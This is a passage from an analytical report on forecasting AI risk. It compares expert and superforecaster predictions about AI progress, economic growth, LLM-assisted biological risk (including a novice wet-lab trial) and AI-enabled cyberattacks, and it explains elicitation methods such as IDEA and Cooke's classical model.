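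*AI 2027*, a more detailed forecast from outside the companies, can look more or less accurate depending on the measure. Published in 2025, this scenario of very rapid progress had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion and says that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, judges the scenario much less favourably, based on real work inside OpenAI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete there with 80% success grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied.

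Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real work is messier. This would also explain how the panel could be too cautious about benchmarks but right about the economy. METR's trial with programmers found a similar gap between AI's abilities and its usefulness, although with much older tools.

### Economists, AI specialists and growth

Ezra Karger, who also leads the panel's research, and his colleagues ran a separate survey in 2026 on how AI would affect economic growth. The largest group was the public, with 401 people, followed by 69 economists and 38 superforecasters. Another 52 respondents were AI specialists, 27 of them from industry and 25 from policy. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises the results for investors.

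Participants first estimated the likelihood of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast economic growth in each case. This separates two disagreements that an ordinary growth forecast mixes together. Someone may expect little extra growth because they think AI will stall, or because they think even very capable AI will change the economy slowly.

The groups gave fairly similar probabilities to the three scenarios. AI specialists and the public leaned slightly towards rapid progress, and superforecasters towards slow progress. Disagreement was much greater within the groups than between them, as on the panel.

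All the groups expected almost no extra economic growth if AI progress was slow, and an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year if it was moderate. They expected a substantial increase if progress was rapid, but only the AI specialists thought annual growth would exceed 4%. Even the other groups' forecasts for rapid progress allow for a large change, because a country becomes about 22% richer in five years if it grows at 4% a year, compared with about 10% at 2%.

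Klement suspects that the AI specialists' higher forecasts partly reflect their interest in promoting AI. They may also know more about what AI will be able to do, but that can't fully explain the difference, because everyone forecast growth under the same assumed progress. Given that progress, growth depends on how companies, workers and regulators respond to new technology, and economists have more relevant training in this than AI specialists. That training doesn't guarantee accuracy, since academics who knew the relevant field were no better at predicting the results of social-science experiments. At most one of the three scenarios will have occurred by the end of 2030, so the growth forecasts for the other two can never be scored.

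## Biosecurity specialists and superforecasters on AI-assisted biological risk

A conditional forecast is more useful when someone can soon find out whether the condition holds. In a Forecasting Research Institute study of biological risk, raters estimated how likely a human-caused epidemic would be if language models reached certain levels of ability, and when they expected models to reach them. Researchers can test whether models have reached those levels, even if nobody ever observes such an epidemic. The institute later asked a similar group to predict the result of a laboratory trial of whether language models help novices do the practical work.

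### The raters and their estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the study, published in July 2025. According to TIME, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The raters were 46 specialists in biosecurity or biology and 22 superforecasters, with no separate group of AI specialists. Most of the biosecurity and biology specialists had doctorates, and 59% claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work, while the rest claimed one of the two. Some came from leading molecular biology laboratories and others from think tanks or workshops on AI and biosecurity, which probably attract people who already take the risk seriously.

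Raters first estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then re-estimated it under each of 13 hypothetical findings about AI, all dated early 2026. One was that a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. Raters also answered questions about safeguards.

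| What raters assumed | Median specialist's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.3% |
| A model matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' estimates were similar. This is a contrast with the 2022 tournament, where experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for most risks.

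The test score raised the estimate slightly more (to 1.5%) than the practical ability did (to 1.25%). This is odd, because the test matters mainly as a sign that a model might help people do dangerous work, and evidence that half of non-experts can do such work should be more alarming. The two answers don't contradict each other, since the difference is small and the test covers more than one virus. But they suggest that raters took a high score to mean that AI would be useful in the laboratory, which is a separate question.

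Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most capable models private and make them resist attempts to bypass their restrictions, and major economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. Based on the median estimates, these measures would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

Governments and companies have not put this package in place. In the United States, screening of DNA orders was largely voluntary for decades, although *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes growing political support for stronger rules. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, two senators introduced a bill in February 2026 to make screening compulsory, but no such requirement was yet in force. Anyone can also download some capable models, such as DeepSeek's. The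 0.4% estimate therefore assumes much stronger protection than exists today.

Worries about dangerous information also limit how raters can work on biological risk. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that participants in the 2022 tournament forecast catastrophic outbreaks without writing down their reasons, because the organisers feared the explanations could be hazardous. This precaution may make biosecurity panels somewhat less accurate, since forecasters in the IARPA tournament did better in teams that argued about their reasons.

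### What the conditional design can check

As with the cruxes in the tournament's follow-up, a rater's estimates with and without the condition should average to the baseline when weighted by how likely the rater thinks each case is. If a rater gives 0.3% as the baseline and 1.5% if the condition holds, they can think the condition at most 20% likely, because a higher probability would push the baseline above 0.3% even if the risk without the condition were zero. If they think the condition 5% likely, their estimate without it must be about 0.24%. A group's medians need not fit together exactly, because the median rater may be a different person on each question.

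*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the raters thought an early success on the virology test was unlikely, with the median respondent expecting it after 2030. Both specialists and superforecasters thought the capabilities that would raise the risk were years away, and most specialists expected them between 2030 and 2040.

OpenAI's o3 model met the condition in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The institute established this with SecureBio, the non-profit that created the test. The institute thinks models had probably also reached another of the listed capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Both the experts in biology and the superforecasters were therefore wrong by at least five years.

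They had some excuse, because SecureBio introduced the test publicly in spring 2025, so during the survey they had no published series of scores to extend. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, later evaluated 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the text-only part of the test more than quadrupled over that period, and o3 did twice as well as expert virologists. Seeing this trend would have given them reason to expect an earlier date.

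The estimates of harm are much harder to check, as with other rare events. A year without an epidemic would barely distinguish a risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%.

Meeting the condition also does not make 1.5% the current risk. TIME treated the conditional estimate that way when it reported that AI could have made human-caused pandemics five times more likely than a year earlier. Raters were imagining that AI had reached a level in early 2026 that most of them did not expect until after 2030, so they may have assumed that AI would be advancing unusually fast in other ways too. Once a model has passed the test, people can look at those other developments directly.

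A later survey suggests that the actual test result alarmed people less than the hypothetical one. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey that the institute planned after o3 had met the condition. The median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage without killing 100,000 people. The raters were a different group, and some may not have heard about o3, so the comparison can't show that anyone changed their mind. It is still a reason not to quote the fivefold increase as experts' current view.

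### A trial with 153 novices

The same survey asked for forecasts of the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked through up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them, who could use language models as well as the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone had the same equipment and materials, and the staff gave them goals rather than instructions.

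Participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four people (5.2%) with language models did so, as did five (6.6%) without them. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

The trial had too few successes to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with language models and 19% without. Given the much lower rate they found in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large reduction and more than a doubling.

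Other measures favoured the language models. Participants who had them were more successful on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. A larger share of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked in the later tasks. Because completion rates were so low, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined the results. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore looks more likely than none, while a very large one for novices using these models looks unlikely.

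### From test scores to laboratory work

The participants could use o3, the model that had matched the best virologists, and the developers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The trial is therefore close to a direct test of what the survey's condition means for novices. Few of them completed the core tasks, even with such a model to help them.

Hong and colleagues suggest that questions written by experts leave out some of the difficulty a novice faces. The specialists who write tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test know which details matter and what to call them. A novice has to notice a problem, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, recognise a wrong answer and then carry out the right one by hand. On one of the core tasks, the models often gave wrong information, and participants with access to the models requested the right materials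 no more often than those without.

The participants' habits support this explanation but don't prove it. Forty per cent of those with language models never uploaded an image, so the model may have lacked information an expert would have given it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do a task teaches more than reading about it. But on the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used the models more did no better, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result.

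A high score is better evidence that a model could help people who already know the field, because they can ask precise questions and check the answers. Transformer found that most of the biosecurity experts it interviewed worried more about trained people misusing AI than about novices doing so. The trial doesn't address that risk, so its result is no reason to dismiss it.

The trial also provides little evidence about a complete attack. Participants received their materials, worked on separate and partly simplified tasks, and did not have to avoid detection, so real misuse would be harder. But they had only four hours of training in using language models, and someone with more practice, or a newer model, might get further. Lack of ability isn't the only barrier. Transformer notes that the United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine a year, yet biological attacks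 remain extremely rare. Raters who agree about what AI can do may still give very different estimates of harm because they disagree about how many people would want to cause it.

Newer models score far above individual experts on the text-only part of the virology test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 52% for both Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 21.1% for human experts. This suggests that the relevant knowledge has become widely available, but it doesn't show how many novices would succeed in a new trial. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it said it wasn't sure how uplift measured in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already argued that an answer needs both a sound account of how AI could lead to harm and a good way of testing that account.

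### Forecasts of the trial

Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete the core tasks. The table gives their median forecasts alongside the assumptions Hong and colleagues used to plan the trial. The last column shows the rate with language models divided by the rate without them.

| Source | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
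|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial organisers' planning | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to both success rates, followed by the biosecurity specialists and then the virologists. The evidence for this order is moderate, though Parry and colleagues call it robust. None of their tests found a statistically significant difference between groups, and the same order appeared in just over 75% of cases when they resampled the forecasts.

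A ranking of individuals gives stronger evidence that the virologists did worse. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial. Of the 15 most accurate people, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity specialists and none were virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of finding no virologists in the top 15 would be about 1.5%. However, the cut-off was arbitrary, and the questions all concerned a single trial, so a rater who expected too much of novices would have done badly on many of them.

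The virologists look much better when judged on uplift, the factor by which language models multiply the success rate. Their two medians imply an uplift of about 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply 2. The observed ratio was 0.8, and the later combined analysis estimated about 1.3 on the core tasks. So the virologists, who overestimated the novices most, may have had the best idea of how much AI would help them. This is uncertain because a ratio of two medians can differ from the typical person's ratio, and the trial's confidence interval includes every ratio in the table. Anyone who uses such forecasts in a risk model should decide beforehand whether the model needs the success rate or the uplift, since the two can favour different raters.

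### Estimates of risk after the trial

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the result and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable, because the trial measured one of several obstacles and used models that would be old by 2028.

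Forecasters who had predicted the trial well held fairly similar views on the wider risk to the sample as a whole. Before the result, the median was 0.18% among the 15 most accurate and 0.3% among everyone. Estimates varied far more within the whole sample, where a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. Estimates were closer together in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had also seen each other's answers, so some may have moved towards the group.

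The forecasters also considered what a new trial in 2026 might find. If 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7%. If half succeeded with the models, the estimate was 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that specialists in the earlier study gave when they assumed that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. A fivefold improvement in novices' laboratory success roughly doubled the forecasters' estimate, whereas the earlier specialists had raised theirs fivefold for a test score alone.

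A second trial could check the practical part of these forecasts. The median forecaster expected 7% of novices with language models to complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The forecasters had just seen a disappointing result, and their cautious forecasts could turn out too low, as the forecasts of the virology test did.

### Knowledge of biology and knowledge of AI

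Deep knowledge of virology did not help people predict how novices would do. One likely reason is that virologists usually meet beginners who have a supervisor and colleagues to guide them, and the trial's participants had neither. Expert advice had also misled the organisers about which tasks would be hard. Novices did better than expected at one task that supposedly depends on skills learned from a mentor, and worse than expected at others. Experience of watching unsupervised beginners might have been more useful than scientific expertise.

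Knowledge of AI would probably have helped most in predicting when a model would match the virologists on the test. In the 2022 tournament, AI's benchmark results surprised domain experts less than superforecasters. AI specialists might have predicted an earlier date, but neither biosecurity survey had a pool of them, so this is a guess. A published record of earlier scores might have helped as much at less cost.

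AI specialists are less likely to have predicted the laboratory trial well. In METR's trial with programmers, machine-learning experts were wrong about even the direction of the effect. Hong and colleagues probably came closest to combining the two kinds of knowledge, since they chose models based on their performance in biology, consulted experts and ran pilot tests. They still planned for a success rate almost eight times the actual one. Planning assumptions are not quite forecasts, but the size of this error is a reason not to expect a few people with both kinds of expertise to solve the problem.

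It makes more sense to divide the question. People who follow AI closely can estimate when a model will reach a given test score, while trials and good generalist forecasters can indicate how much a model with that score would help people in practice. Biosecurity specialists are better placed to judge the other obstacles to an attack. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* shows one way to connect these parts, using historical cases, comparison classes and expert judgement to convert test results into estimates of risk. Its main scenario concerns how many more science and engineering undergraduates could do the work with AI, which a trial can help to measure. Cybersecurity specialists have divided such questions further, with separate conditional estimates for the steps of an attack.

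## Cybersecurity specialists: structured panels and weighted experts

Dividing a question into parts helps only if someone can estimate each part. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, small panels of specialists have made many of these estimates. Nobody has data that link an AI model's test scores to criminals' success, so the estimated risk depends heavily on how organisers question the specialists and weight each one's answers.

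### From separate estimates to a yearly loss

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine risk models for attacks ranging from amateur fraud to state espionage. SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk, led the work. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The researchers first used incident data and published cases to estimate these factors for a world without useful AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model of a given ability.

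Some invented figures show how the estimates combine. If 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, the yearly loss is $10 million. Suppose AI raises the number of groups and the attempts per group by 20% each, the success rate to 7%, and the damage per success by 10%. The yearly loss then more than doubles, to about $22 million, although none of the four factors rises by more than 40%.

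The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, because in the models an attack has several steps and succeeds only if all of them do. Experts are asked to estimate the chance that each step succeeds, assuming the previous one did. Without that instruction, their estimates would be hard to combine. If two steps each succeed half the time, both could succeed in anywhere from 0% to 50% of attempts, depending on how often the same attackers succeed at both.

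A computer then draws values from the experts' ranges many times to produce a distribution of yearly losses. In each draw, it takes the values for every factor from one expert, and it selects all the experts equally often.

### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In this method, experts answer a questionnaire alone, then revise their answers after the organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary, often with reasons. This may continue for several rounds, until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. But experts who never talk may not notice that they have understood a question differently, and some may simply move their answers towards the middle of the group's range.

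The IDEA protocol keeps the private estimates but adds a conversation. It comes largely from ecology, where officials often have to make decisions about a species before anyone has good data on it. Hemming and Burgman (2018), in *Who to Trust?*, use the future of Australia's koala populations as an example. The name stands for the four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the background material and gives a first estimate privately, with reasons.
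2. Discuss: the experts see each other's answers, and a facilitator asks them to explain the differences.
3. Estimate: each expert gives a second estimate, again privately.
4. Aggregate: the organiser combines the second estimates mathematically.

The discussion is meant to expose ambiguous wording and let the experts share evidence. They don't have to agree at the end, so the organiser can report how much they still disagree, which a negotiated consensus would hide.

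The IDEA protocol has done well on questions whose answers later became known. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) had 76 people in eight groups forecast 14 events and conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and discussion improved both. This is only indirect evidence about AI, because the reef has long records and familiar processes.

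### Asking for a range in four parts

In IDEA, experts give four numbers for every quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the first two. Suppose an expert estimates how many of 100 attempts would succeed and answers 20, 60, 35 and 70%. To compare experts who chose different confidence levels, analysts can stretch or shrink each range in proportion. For a 90% range, they would multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70, giving a range of about 16 to 67.

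The more common method is to set a confidence level and ask people for a range that matches it, but people are bad at this. Their 90% confidence ranges typically contain the right answer about half the time, according to research reviewed in Haran's dissertation.

The four-part question seems to reduce this overconfidence without eliminating it. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) ran three studies with a total of 79 specialists in public health and ecology. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68% of the time. In the two studies that compared the four-part question with the usual method, overconfidence was about 0.6 standard deviations lower with the four-part question. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be very small.

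The improvement probably occurs because judging a range is easier than constructing one to match a set level of confidence. Someone who is asked for a 90% range may write down whatever seems plausible and never check whether they are 90% confident in it. With the four-part question, they can write down the same range and then say how confident they are in it. Later experiments found no clear gain in accuracy from asking for the two extremes first, which is also meant to stop people from fixing on a best guess and adding a little on each side.

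### The 2025 pilot

SaferAI first tried the protocol on a single step of one attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to estimate the chance that a criminal group targeting a large company would succeed in creating the malware it needed. The specialists received a baseline of 25% without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study. They then estimated the chance with AI, given the hardest task the AI model could solve on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Task difficulty was measured by how long the fastest human team took.

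Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and nine took part. The researchers later excluded two who had misunderstood the question, and two more left halfway through the two-hour workshop. For each of five tasks, participants had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The organisers split them into two groups, separating people from the same organisation. The table gives each group's average for the first four tasks, calculated from the published individual answers.

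| Fastest human time on the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A, before discussion | Group A, after | Group B, before discussion | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% | 28% | 42% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43% | 42% | 27% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 40% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 52% | 58% | 34% | 33% |

The groups almost agreed about a weak AI model but were 25 percentage points apart on the strongest model in the table. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy, because real malicious software has to deal with many connected problems at once, and that few people know how to use AI well for such work. Both groups had the same information about the AI model but disagreed about what a test score means outside the test. Forecasters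 of economic effects and laboratory results have had the same disagreement.

Discussion helped correct at least one apparent misunderstanding. A member of Group B changed their answer for the easiest task from 75% to 30%. But on the 244-minute task, discussion moved the groups further apart. One member of Group A went from 40% to 55% after seeing the others' answers of 55% and 60%, and the gap between the groups grew from 18 points to 25. The member may have heard a good argument or may just have followed the majority. Either way, the answers within a group were not independent, so the five people who finished gave closer to two independent opinions than five.

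The combined estimate was 30–35% for the AI models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that Group B's estimates could serve as a cautious minimum. But the data don't show that AI would help even that much, and METR's trial with programmers found that people can work more slowly with a capable model.

Some participants felt they ought to raise their estimates each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty. They also asked what defences the company had, how long the criminals could take, and whether the AI model had to solve a task once or every time. SaferAI later settled the last point in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which defines "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten on that task and all easier ones.

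### Nine specialists and 50 estimates each

The December 2025 study that opened this section gave its panel far more time and a much bigger task. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. This was a convenience sample, made up of people the organisers could find and persuade, so its average can't represent the profession's opinion.

The panel worked on one of the nine risk models, a ransomware attack on a small company. The model had ten factors, and each expert estimated every factor at five levels of AI ability, or about 50 estimates in all. Each estimate needed a best guess, two limits, a confidence level and a written reason, and the experts did everything twice. To reduce the work, the researchers left out steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

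Between the two rounds, superforecasters ran an online workshop in which the experts discussed their answers. The superforecasters questioned the experts' reasoning but gave no estimates of their own, a role that suits people who are good at probabilities but don't know the technical details. The experts also received advice on forecasting and did short calibration exercises, much like the training in the IARPA tournament. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether any of this improved the estimates.

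#### Where the experts disagreed

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the assumed AI model became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. A step that succeeds 60% of the time can't become twice as likely to succeed, but the number of attackers could grow tenfold. The limit on probabilities may therefore hide disagreement about how much AI helps. Even so, an extreme estimate of a quantity can multiply the total loss many times, which an extreme estimate of one probability usually can't do.

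A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was only a third of the baseline figure without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability, which may also have been a slip, or the expert may have thought the benchmark was irrelevant to that factor. The experts' written reasons can help an organiser tell which. With 50 estimates per person, some slips are almost inevitable, and a panel of nine is too small for them to cancel out.

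Reviewers can catch some errors before a panel sees the estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test in which researchers secretly changed three of 12 baseline probabilities, along with the reasons given for those three, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check all 12. The expert objected to all three changed probabilities. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and reviewers may be less likely to notice small errors than large ones.

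#### Coherence to consensus

Murray and colleagues had no true answers to score the experts against, so they looked for another sign of good judgement. An expert who disagrees with capable colleagues has some reason to be less sure, and should give a wider range. The researchers therefore calculated, across each expert's estimates, the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the group's mean. They call this correlation "coherence to consensus". It is high for an expert who gives narrow ranges when close to the group and wide ones when far from it.

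The nine experts' scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts widened their ranges when they differed from the others, and some hardly did.

As the researchers say, the measure does not show how accurate an expert is, because the whole group could be wrong. Suppose eight experts think AI will raise a success rate from 25% to about 30%, and a ninth, who has watched criminals use it, is confident that the figure will be 60%. If the ninth is right, a narrow range around 60% is a good answer, but it lowers the ninth expert's score. Reciprocal scoring in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had the same weakness. The measure also assumes that all the experts have the same information, which is rarely true of specialists with different jobs. It would be a poor basis for deciding whose estimates should count most.

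### Should every expert count equally?

Even when all nine experts are weighted equally, one very high estimate can dominate the mean. This may have happened in the December study, where the mean of the human experts' distribution lay above the middle half of the values.

In the pilot, the five final estimates for the 244-minute task, weighted equally, also averaged 48%, a figure that nobody in either group had given. If the organisers had known which group was better at predicting real effects from test scores, they could have given its estimates more weight.

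Excluding people is an extreme form of unequal weighting. The pilot's organisers gave two participants a weight of zero because they had misunderstood the question. That was reasonable, but the organisers made the decision after the workshop, when they could see the answers. A weighting rule fixed in advance would have been easier to defend.

#### Cooke's classical model

The best-known rule of this kind is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. It weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. For every question, each expert gives three numbers, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. An expert's weight depends on two scores.

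The calibration score tests whether the answers fall where the expert's numbers imply. The three numbers divide the scale into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers. With 20 seed questions, that means 1, 9, 9 and 1. The method compares these expected shares, p, with the observed shares, s:

D = the sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s/p)

For a perfectly calibrated expert answering N questions, 2N·D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would, by chance, get a result at least as bad as the one observed. It is near 1 for a good match and near 0 for a poor one.

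The information score rewards experts for being specific. For each question it compares the expert's distribution with an even spread across the scale:

information = the sum over the four intervals of p × ln(p/r)

Here r is the share of the scale that an interval covers. An expert whose numbers are close together gets a high score, whether or not the truth lies between them. The method averages this score over the questions and multiplies it by the calibration score. It then divides each expert's product by the sum of all the experts' products, so the weights add up to 100%. Organisers can also give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a threshold.

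#### An example with three experts

Suppose three experts answer 20 seed questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. For simplicity, they all give 50 as their middle number every time and differ only in the width of their ranges. The four counts show how many true answers fell below each expert's range, in its lower half, in its upper half and above it.

| Expert | 90% range | Counts | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
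|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 to 80 | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.220 | 60% |
| B | 30 to 70 | 3, 8, 7, 2 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.146 | 40% |
| C | 45 to 55 | 6, 5, 4, 5 | 0.00001 | 1.76 | 0.00002 | 0% |

For expert B, D is 0.099, so 2ND is 3.96, and a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly 27% of the time. Expert C's ranges contained only nine of the 20 answers when they should have contained 18. C has by far the highest information score but gets almost no weight. Calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands and information scores usually can't, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving precise ranges.

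The organiser then applies these weights to the question of interest. If the three experts' distributions have means of 30%, 45% and 80%, the average is 52% with equal weights and 36% with the performance weights.

### Evidence for and against performance weights

Performance weights always look good on the seed questions used to calculate them, so a fair test has to use other questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 professional studies. They repeatedly calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this strong would be about 0.1%.

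Performance weights beat equal weights on the product of calibration and information, the same measure that determines the weights. On calibration alone, they did worse than equal weights on the new questions. They scored higher overall because their ranges were much more informative. An organiser who needs a usable range may accept the worse calibration, but one who mainly wants to avoid missing a catastrophe may prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

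An earlier test gave weaker support. The decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine of them. A result at least that good would happen by chance about a fifth of the time. Supporters of the classical model reply that the test is unfair, because leaving out a question on which an expert did badly raises that expert's weight on that same question.

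In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued more broadly against the method. They thought unequal weights were unlikely to bring much benefit, because a valid and reliable measure of expertise is so hard to build. An expert who gives good ranges for published statistics may still be poor at judging something new. Writing good seed questions also takes time, and experts may resent being tested.

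The example above shows why reliability is a problem. If one of the answers that fell below expert B's range had fallen inside it, B's calibration score would have risen from 0.27 to 0.57 and B's weight from 40% to 59%, making B the most influential member of the panel. The scores are more reliable for identifying someone like C, whose ranges missed 11 answers out of 20, than for choosing between A and B. A cautious organiser could use seed questions to find badly overconfident experts and weight the rest equally, though no study has tested this on AI risk.

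### Why good seed questions are hard to write for AI risk

Seed questions should call for the same kind of judgement as the main question, as the test question in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment did. Few such questions exist for AI risk.

Statistics on past cybercrime are poor, which makes them an unreliable basis for weighting experts. Attackers reveal little, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Murray and colleagues found that different sources gave widely different values for the same figure. An expert could therefore lose weight for disagreeing with a wrong number. Questions about figures from before criminals used AI would also test only experts' knowledge of cybercrime, not their judgement of how AI changes it.

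Questions about benchmark scores, by contrast, resolve clearly and quickly, but predicting the scores requires knowledge of AI progress. Both groups in the pilot could have predicted Cybench scores perfectly and still disagreed about what the scores mean for criminals. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was unrelated to estimates of long-run risk, so weighting forecasters by performance would probably have done little to settle their disagreement about that risk either.

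Trials that measure how much AI helps people are closer to what organisers need, and an expert who predicts several of them well has shown the right skill. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes registering predictions before cybersecurity trials and comparing the risk models with data from companies that track attacks. Because AI models and criminals' behaviour are both changing, it is hard to tell from such data what caused a rise in attacks.

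There are also too few trials for the classical model, which needs at least ten or so reasonably independent seed questions. The 12 questions about the biological laboratory trial were not independent enough. No trial can directly test the most serious attacks, because researchers cannot recruit a state's intelligence service and assign half of its staff to work without AI. Trials also cover only existing AI systems, while risk models often need estimates for future AI systems.

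### A shortage of people who know both fields

Seed questions would also take up more of the experts' limited time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* says that a single risk model can require up to a month of part-time work from each expert. With nine experts on each, all nine risk models would have needed up to 81 months of part-time work. Murray and colleagues used the human panel for one risk model and language models simulating experts for the other eight.

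Participants in the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling noted that few people know both AI and the relevant field. Jackson and colleagues expect a working knowledge of AI to become more common. Cybersecurity is probably in a better position than biology because its specialists already work with software.

For now, the same people keep appearing in these studies. At least three of the pilot's named participants also co-wrote the December study, and one of the pilot's own authors took part in its panel. This overlap is understandable in a new field, and it means the participants understood the method. But a second panel drawn from the same few people can't provide much independent confirmation of the first, because those people may share assumptions about what AI can do.

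Using five factors in the risk model instead of ten would halve the number of estimates from 50 to 25 and leave each expert time to answer 20 seed questions. Some workshop participants doubted that detailed risk models are worth the extra estimates when the data are so poor, since the detail can make a result look more accurate than it is. Extra factors also add correlations to consider, with 10 possible pairs among five factors and 45 among ten. Most risk models assume that the factors are independent, which is doubtful here because an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others.

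## Rating severity and priority: a Delphi panel and the public

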